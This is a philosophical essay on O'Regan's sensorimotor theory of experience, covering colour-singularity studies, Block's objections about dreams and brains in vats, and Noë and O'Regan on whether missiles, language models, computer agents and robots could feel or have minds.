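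Johnson and Wright objected in *Reply to Philipona and O'Regan* that only 38 of the 110 languages have basic words for all four colours, and that the peak for blue is two steps off in both hue and lightness. They also complained that the index ranks a surface with eigenvalues of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 as more singular than one with three eigenvalues of 0.09. This complaint seems mistaken, since the second surface is a very dark grey, and a measure that counted it as singular would count every dark surface as singular. Their best point was that Philipona and O'Regan had compared the two patterns largely by eye.

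Witzel, Cinotti and O'Regan (2015), in *What determines the relationship between color naming, unique hues, and sensory singularities*, found that singularity explained 41 per cent of the variance in how often people chose each chip. They then changed the model's components one at a time. Singularity explained 40 per cent of the variance under fluorescent light and 32 per cent under randomly generated lights. The pattern also held when they replaced the human cones with very different sensors, provided that these covered the whole visible spectrum.

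The match did not hold for less saturated surfaces. The original chips were the most saturated available for each hue and lightness, and some hues come in much more saturated chips than others. When Witzel and colleagues capped the saturation, singularity explained only 2 per cent of the variance. This comparison is a little unfair, because people rarely choose dull chips as their best examples of a colour. That objection does not apply to unique hues, which depend on hue alone, and the peaks no longer fell near those either. In the model's favour, peaks did appear near the unique hues in the 2006 analysis when surfaces were compared by a different, physical measure of purity, and there is some evidence of similar peaks among natural surfaces. The original match may still be due in good part to the pigments in the chips.

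Witzel and colleagues also made artificial surfaces that produce the same cone signals as the original chips under white light but have different singularities. These surfaces matter for the theory too, because two of them can look the same under that light although they obey different laws. O'Regan can say that they would come to look different if the viewer took them into another room, but they still look the same to her before she moves.

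The matrix also doesn't include movement. It describes how light changes at a surface, and people can learn this just as well when a cloud passes as when they tilt the surface by hand. Witzel and colleagues reply that people usually learn the laws of red through action, because fast changes of light occur mainly when they move or tilt things, but that does not make action part of those laws.

### Explaining feel or redefining it

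Even if a better colour model predicted perfectly which hues stand out, one could still fairly ask why seeing them feels like anything. O'Regan thought that people who ask this mistakenly treat experience as a thing that something must generate. He compared the question with the search for a vital spirit that was supposed to make matter live. Biologists stopped looking for the spirit once they came to think of life as a set of things that organisms do. The theory's "wager", as O'Regan and Degenaar call it, is that the same move will work for experience. O'Regan acknowledged to Block that the theory is in some sense "not an explanation, but a definition of feel".

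David Chalmers has long objected to the comparison with life. Vitalists doubted that physical processes could make an organism grow, heal and reproduce, and the doubt went away when biologists showed how they do. Someone who asks why squeezing a sponge feels like something already accepts that the fingers press and that the brain detects the result. Telling her that this is what "feel" means will not help, because she wanted to know why any experience accompanies these processes.

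O'Regan's better argument is that his four properties explain why people *say* there is something it is like to see red and nothing it is like to know a telephone number. The properties do explain this, and if nothing else needs explaining, he has solved the problem. But he would have to argue separately that nothing else does, because a definition cannot show it.

### Block's challenge

Block thought the theory failed even before the hard problem, at the question of which laws make an experience one of red. Imagining red things or dreaming of them can be a lot like seeing red, so he challenged O'Regan to name one sensorimotor law that all three experiences share and that experiences of green lack.

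Block gave the example of an afterimage. A person who stares at a red rectangle and then looks at white paper sees a green rectangle, which grows as she moves the paper away. O'Regan gave a good reply. He said that an afterimage looks like a coloured surface that behaves oddly because it moves with the eyes, fades, and grows when it should shrink. He also had an answer to the experiment in which people accurately grip blocks that they barely see at the edge of vision. Being able to grip them, he said, is part of what seeing at the edge of vision is like, as is being able to step over a kerb without looking down.

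Dreams and mental images are harder for the theory to explain because they need no light and no movement. Block asked readers to imagine a capital D, turn it a quarter-turn anticlockwise and place it on top of a J. Most people picture an umbrella, but few could say where the light in their image was coming from. O'Regan answered that during vivid imagery and dreams the brain is in a state like its state during real seeing, "tuned" to the laws of red even though no interaction is taking place.

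Block replied that "tuned" was only a metaphor and considered two literal meanings. If it meant that the person *knows* the law, O'Regan would be using access to explain the quality of an experience, when he had introduced access to explain how people become conscious of that quality. If it meant that she *could* interact in the right way, it would apply too widely, since Block could squeeze a sponge at any time but was not feeling anything soft at that moment. O'Regan rejected both readings and said that the brain detects which law applies, sometimes wrongly, without the person thinking about it. This is clear enough for the sponge, but it does not meet Block's challenge, because O'Regan never said what the brain detects in a dream of red that it does not detect in a dream of green, apart from "the laws of red".

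Block then argued that if the right brain state is enough for a dream of red, a brain in a vat in that state would experience red too, even if it had reached that state by chance and had never had a body. Noë had rejected this conclusion, but O'Regan accepted it, provided that the vat gave the brain a perfect illusion of a physical environment and the brain had fully encoded the person's past, including the red things she had seen. Block had already described such a view as a capitulation, because it makes a state of the brain the minimal physical basis of experience.

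O'Regan denied that he had given anything up. He said that the experience of red is an interaction with the world, which the brain state usually enables, and not the brain state itself. He called dreams and brains in vats "pathological cases", in which the person thinks she is interacting with the world but is not. This does not answer Block. If the brain in the vat really experiences red, there is an experience without an interaction, so an experience cannot simply be an interaction. O'Regan could have said that the brain would only seem to itself to experience red, but he said that it would experience red.

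A more modest theory survives, on which a brain state is an experience of red because of the laws it is tuned to. This still conflicts with Block's view that neuroscience is more likely to explain why a given state feels as it does, though he admits that nobody yet has the concepts to do it. O'Regan can at least partly explain why softness differs from hardness, or why a few hues stand out from the rest. Block replied that it is just as mysterious why a pattern of interaction should go with a particular feel as why a brain state should. That seems right about why feels exist, but less so about why they differ, where the sponge example gives O'Regan a real advantage. Block thought the advantage trivial, because "soft" just means yielding to pressure, and he pointed out that feeling hot or being in pain requires no activity at all.

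The concession also changes the role of learning. Earlier in the exchange, O'Regan had said that a person can vividly imagine softness only if she has learned the relevant laws. A brain that came together by chance has learned nothing, but O'Regan agreed that it would be enough for the brain to have the structure that learning would have left behind.

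## Whether a machine could have experience

In their 2001 article, O'Regan and Noë had already described a missile that does much of what their theory requires of a perceiver. It follows an enemy aeroplane by camera. When the missile turns left, the image of the plane shifts to the right, and when it slows down, the image shrinks by a predictable amount. The guidance system has to allow for such changes to stay on target, so O'Regan and Noë called it "tuned to" the sensorimotor laws of tracking aeroplanes.

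O'Regan and Noë wrote that a creature, "or a machine for that matter", is visually aware only if it also uses its mastery of the sensorimotor laws for thought and planning. The missile neither thinks nor plans, so by this standard it is not aware of the plane. They did not say whether it sees anything.

They also noted that what counts as mastery depends on what a system is for. At a funfair, the missile's guidance system might have to make scary lunges that would be useless in combat. But these purposes belong to the army or the owner of the fair, and they don't matter to the missile. Noë came to think that machines have no minds because nothing matters to them. O'Regan thinks a machine like the missile mainly lacks a self and the right kind of cognitive access, and that engineers could supply both.

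### Noë on minds and living things

In *Action in Perception*, seeing requires a practical understanding of how movement changes sensation. A guided missile comes fairly close to meeting this condition, depending on what counts as understanding. Noë set a stricter condition in *Out of Our Heads*. He wrote that computers can't think, largely for the same reason that brains can't, which is that meaningful thought arises only for a whole animal engaged with its surroundings. He said the same of experiences such as the taste of licorice.

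A computer on a desk and a brain in a jar both fail the test because each is at best a part of something that thinks. The argument therefore does not depend on what the computer is made of. This might suggest that a computer could become part of a thinking thing if an engineer gave it the right sort of body. Whether Noë can accept this depends on what he means by an animal.

Noë means a living thing with needs. In *Life Is the Way the Animal Is in the World* (2008), he said that the problem of consciousness and the problem of life are in effect the same. A biologist who sees a bacterium only as a set of chemical reactions cannot ask what it needs, because chemicals don't need anything. Once she sees it as a single thing, distinct from its surroundings, she can ask what its goals are, and it at least makes sense to talk about a mind. Noë did not say that a bacterium has one. His book goes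 a little further and credits organisms with "at least incipient mindfulness", in a passage quoted by the online review *Books* (2013). The reviewer pointed out that plants ought to have it too.

None of this rules out artificial life. In *Back Talk*, Noë told Smallwood that nobody knows how to make life in a test tube, but that describes what people know now. Elsewhere in the book, he advised roboticists to try to make robots with habits instead of clever ones, since only a being with habits could have a mind like ours. He probably wouldn't have given this advice if he thought no robot could ever have a mind, although habits might be necessary without being enough.

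In New Hampshire Public Radio's *Artificial Intelligence, Really, Is Pseudo-Intelligence* (2014), Noë wrote that he would start worrying when IBM had made machines with the agency and awareness of an amoeba. An amoeba seeks food and, as he put it, makes itself. IBM's computer Watson had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but Noë thought it had not done anything, because people had used Watson to play *Jeopardy!* much as they use a clock to tell the time. At this point he held that nobody had yet made an artificial mind and that building more powerful computers would not bring anyone closer to making one.

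### Noë on language models

Noë sounds more categorical in his 2024 essay *Rage against the machine*. He wrote that computers do nothing, that they "don't even compute", and that no computer can do what people do when they make meaning. He applied this to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

Noë argues that human activity always involves struggle. A pianist has to adapt her hands and posture to the keyboard, and she makes music partly by resisting it. Speakers change their language by questioning each other's words, asking for repetition and arguing about what they meant. Noë calls this entanglement, because criticising an activity is part of carrying it out. He thinks people struggle because the world disturbs them and they care about how things go. He wrote that computers have no concerns of their own and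 don't invent new games or new language.

Noë traced the mistake of overlooking all this to Alan Turing, who proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of how well a machine could take a player's part in a guessing game. Turing said the players should type their answers so that their voices wouldn't give them away, but Noë argued that typing also removes breath, movement and feeling from speech, leaving only strings of symbols that a computer can process. He thought Turing's idea of games left out just as much. A child at a chess tournament may be sick with nerves, and Noë considered that possibility part of what makes chess a human game.

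The claim that computers make no new games is the weakest part of the essay. In 2007 Cameron Browne's program Ludi devised a board game, Yavalath, that people later bought and played. Noë could reasonably reply that Ludi did not want a new game and did not care whether anybody liked it, but his argument would then depend on concern rather than invention.

The philosopher Siddharth Muthukrishnan raised a broader objection in a comment on the Leiter Reports post *Computers plainly can't think* (2024). A person absorbed in a well-defined mathematical problem does not ask whether it is worth solving, and a driver usually doesn't question the rules of the road. If thinking requires such reflection, neither is thinking. Noë wrote that conflict need only be *potentially* present, so he can reply that the mathematician could stop and reflect. But Muthukrishnan answered that a language model can do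 this too, since it may respond to a badly worded problem by pointing out the ambiguity and asking what the user meant.

Another commenter defended Noë by arguing that the essay is mainly about difficulty: a pianist struggles because she *wants* to play well, and a machine cannot want to play well, just as it cannot want to eat. This reading fits better with what Noë had written about the amoeba. An amoeba does not criticise its own way of looking for food, so if entanglement were the test of having any mind, it would fail along with the computer. Noë needs entanglement only for human thought. His account of mind in general depends on the claim that only living things have concerns, which he asserts in the essay more than he argues for it.

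### O'Regan's robot

O'Regan required much less. *How to Make a Robot that Feels* (Arrabales and O'Regan, 2010) sets out his reasoning, which starts from the idea that a feel is a way of interacting with something. A robot can squeeze a sponge or turn a piece of red paper in the light. Its interactions can also have the properties that give human experience its sensory presence. For example, a robot with a camera on its head has some bodiliness, since its input changes whenever the head turns, and engineers can add grabbiness by letting a sudden noise interrupt whatever the robot is computing.

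To be conscious of the feel, the robot must also have a notion of self, and this self must have cognitive access to the fact that the interaction is happening. O'Regan held that neither requirement is part of the hard problem, because both are computational problems that AI and robotics can deal with. If he is right, a robot would not need biology or new physics to feel.

Convergent Science Network interviewed O'Regan when his 2011 book had just come out, and asked whether the robot in the *Terminator* films would feel pain as it sank into a boiling vat. He said it would, because once a robot behaves in the way we call having a feel, it has one, and engineers would not have to add a special ingredient. He also said a mechanical gripper could obey the law of softness as well as a hand can. But he thought softness would probably feel different to two people who exchanged muscles, so a robot's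 feel of softness might not be much like ours.

Paine (2014), in *Heideggerian Credentials?*, quotes the 2011 book on the self. A chess computer has a simple kind of cognitive access, since it uses its opponent's moves to choose its own. To be conscious of a move, the computer would have to know that it was poised to use that move, and be able to respond in other ways, such as commenting on the move or ignoring it and talking about the weather. If its self were well developed, it would also know that it was supposed to want to win and that both players had agreed to follow the rules. Such a machine was imaginary in 2011, but language models can now discuss a game, explain what each player is trying to do and change the subject.

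This condition seems to imply that a robot with a good grasp of its social position could be more fully conscious of pain than a baby is. O'Regan wrote that a baby cries and pulls away from whatever hurts it, but that it has too little of a self to feel pain as adults do. Anyone who is more certain that babies suffer than that any theory of the self is right will take this as a reason to doubt O'Regan's.

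O'Regan was still confident about machine consciousness in May 2021. In a talk announced in IDSIA's *Why machines will soon have phenomenal consciousness*, he argued that nothing stops machines from becoming conscious "very soon", by which he meant within the coming decades. He suggested that people may believe in the hard problem because they want to keep something unique to humans. Perhaps some do, but this doesn't show that they are wrong. His forecast depends entirely on his theory. If today's machines lack only selves and cognitive access, a few decades may even be a cautious estimate. But if they lack something else, we can infer little from rapid progress in AI about when they will be conscious.

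Noë and O'Regan both defend their views by comparing experience with life. O'Regan compares feel with the vital spirit once thought to explain life. He treats whether a virus is alive as a matter of definition, and he thinks the word "feel" is similar. Noë agrees that life is not a substance inside the animal, but he concludes that mind and life go together. The two views are close, because if being alive is a matter of what a thing does, a machine that did the same things would be alive, and it might then meet Noë's condition for having a mind. They still disagree about whether a machine could feel without having anything like an organism's needs.

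### What a robot would care about

Paine's objection falls between the two positions. She is sympathetic to O'Regan and thinks he was right to include a self, but she argues that he left out what makes a self care about anything. In the 2011 book, O'Regan treated emotions such as fear and shame as additions to sensory experience. On his account, a person feels afraid when she becomes aware of changes in her heartbeat and other bodily reactions and interprets them.

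Paine replies that O'Regan's own account of perception depends on emotion. He says that people see only what interests them, and nobody can be interested in the world without caring how things turn out. She draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that mood comes before thought and makes it possible to direct oneself towards anything, and on neuroscientists such as Jaak Panksepp, who trace the sense of being an "I" to the brain's emotional systems.

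O'Regan could answer that interest is just a matter of priorities, which engineers can program. A cleaning robot already gives priority to dirt. It seems wrong to say the robot cares about dirt, but it is hard to explain why. The reason cannot be only that somebody else gave the robot its goals, because animals did not choose to be hungry either. A better explanation is that an animal dies if it does not eat, whereas nothing happens to the robot if the floor stays dirty. This explanation brings Paine's objection much closer to Noë's view.

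Other writers argue on different grounds that the inside of the body matters. Stapleton, in *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment*, holds that artificial systems would need an internal body to be cognitive in the way we are, because at least some details of our physiology matter to cognition and consciousness. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or more like a living thing. If they are right, a robot that met all of O'Regan's conditions could still lack experience. But neither argument shows that O'Regan misread his own theory, since a sensorimotor law relates movements to input and does not involve metabolism.

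### Three machines

Noë has given his verdict on language models. Beyond that, we can only infer how he and O'Regan would judge particular machines from the conditions they set.

A language model that only reads and writes text has, according to Noë, at most the "shell or semblance" of human language. It does well on those of O'Regan's conditions where the missile does badly, since it can use a fact in reasoning, describe what it is doing and talk about itself as something that others may credit with wishes and plans. This is weak evidence of a self, because a model trained on human writing would produce such text whether or not it had one. Even if the model has a self, that self has very little to feel. The model can explain how red paper looks in the shade, but it has no eyes to move over the paper. Its output affects its later input, because users reply to it, but this regularity is nothing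 like the laws of sight or touch. O'Regan should therefore say that the model might think, in his sense, without having any sensory feel.

Suppose the model works as an agent on a computer. It receives an image of the screen, moves the pointer, clicks, and receives a new image. Its actions change the image according to sensorimotor laws, or something very similar. Scrolling down moves the text up, and closing a window reveals whatever was behind it. The 2001 article gives O'Regan an answer to the objection that a pointer is not a body. In it, O'Regan and Noë imagined engineers steering an underwater vessel after a sea monster has mixed up its cables. The engineers can work out which controls move the vessel and which lights belong to which sensors by pressing buttons and watching how the panel changes. O'Regan and Noë thought that the brain is in much the same position. If so, what matters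 is how input depends on action, and a pointer could count as a very simple limb.

Such an agent would still have little grabbiness if it saw only a series of still images, because it would miss a window that opened and closed between two of them. On O'Regan's account, the agent might have a faint feel of a kind that people do not have, provided that it also had a self with access to what it was doing. Noë would presumably say that the user is doing the work *with* the agent, as people once played *Jeopardy!* with Watson. This is harder to accept than it was for a clock, because an agent asked to buy a train ticket might find one website down and try another without the user deciding to switch. Noë would still say that the user is doing the work, because the agent has no need to travel.

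A robot with cameras and limbs is the most difficult case for both Noë and O'Regan. It can press a sponge, detect that the sponge gives way, turn towards a crash behind it and report that it is holding something soft. Under O'Regan's conditions, the remaining question is whether the robot's self has access to the interaction or only to a label. In some robots, one model interprets the scene and plans in words, while another turns the plan into movements. If the planner receives only the word "soft", its access to the softness is roughly that of a person who has been told the sponge is soft. If it can also detect that the squeezing is happening now, and use this to decide what to do, O'Regan would have to say that the robot feels the softness.

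Noë could grant that this robot has much of the skill he described in *Action in Perception*. He would still ask whether it needs anything. It may return to its charger when its battery runs low, which resembles an animal searching for food. But its owner can switch it off for a year and then back on, whereas an animal has to keep itself going all the time. A robot that had to rebuild its own parts from materials it found would be much closer to the amoeba, and Noë's remarks about artificial life give him no obvious reason to deny that it had the beginnings of a mind.

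### Whether the body has to be real

O'Regan's concession about the brain in a vat makes his conditions even easier to meet. Arrabales had earlier asked him about patients who seemed to be in a vegetative state but could change their brain activity at will. O'Regan answered much as he and Noë had about paralysis in 2001, but added that the patient can be wrong about what her movements would do, as a dreamer is. He compared her experience to feeling at home on the sofa, which depends on knowing the way to the kitchen, not on going there. He still required the patient to have moved and sensed things earlier in her life, but his later concession to Block removed even this requirement.

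O'Regan does not think it matters whether a system is made of cells. So if a brain in a vat can experience red when given a perfect illusion of having a body, it is hard to see why a computer could not. A program with simulated eyes and hands in a simulated room should be able to experience red too, as long as it has a self and the right access.

Noë is closer to this than one might expect. In his 2008 talk, he allowed that there would be consciousness in "a world in a vat", and agreed that we would have our present experiences if a scientist gave our brains the right stimulation. He argued that the scientist would be supplying the brain with a new body and world. So he can accept a virtual world, provided that something living is in it, but he cannot easily accept a simulated *animal*, because a simulated amoeba does not feed itself or keep itself alive.

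O'Regan's view may now imply that the text-only model could experience red too. The 2001 article requires a perceiver to be using its mastery of the laws of red at the time, so storing them is not enough. The missile may store programs for following many kinds of plane, though it uses only the one that fits its current target. But the brain in the vat is not exploring anything red either. It only registers, wrongly, that the laws of red apply. If a language model could register the same thing while reading about a sunset, O'Regan would need a reason to deny that it experiences red.

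The best reason available to O'Regan is that the brain in the vat has a skill that the text-only model lacks. If a surgeon gave the brain a working pair of eyes, it would already know how to look around with them. The model could not use a camera until engineers had trained it further. But the robot's control system already has the skill, so on O'Regan's view it could go on having experiences even after engineers disconnected it from its cameras and limbs and fed it false signals.
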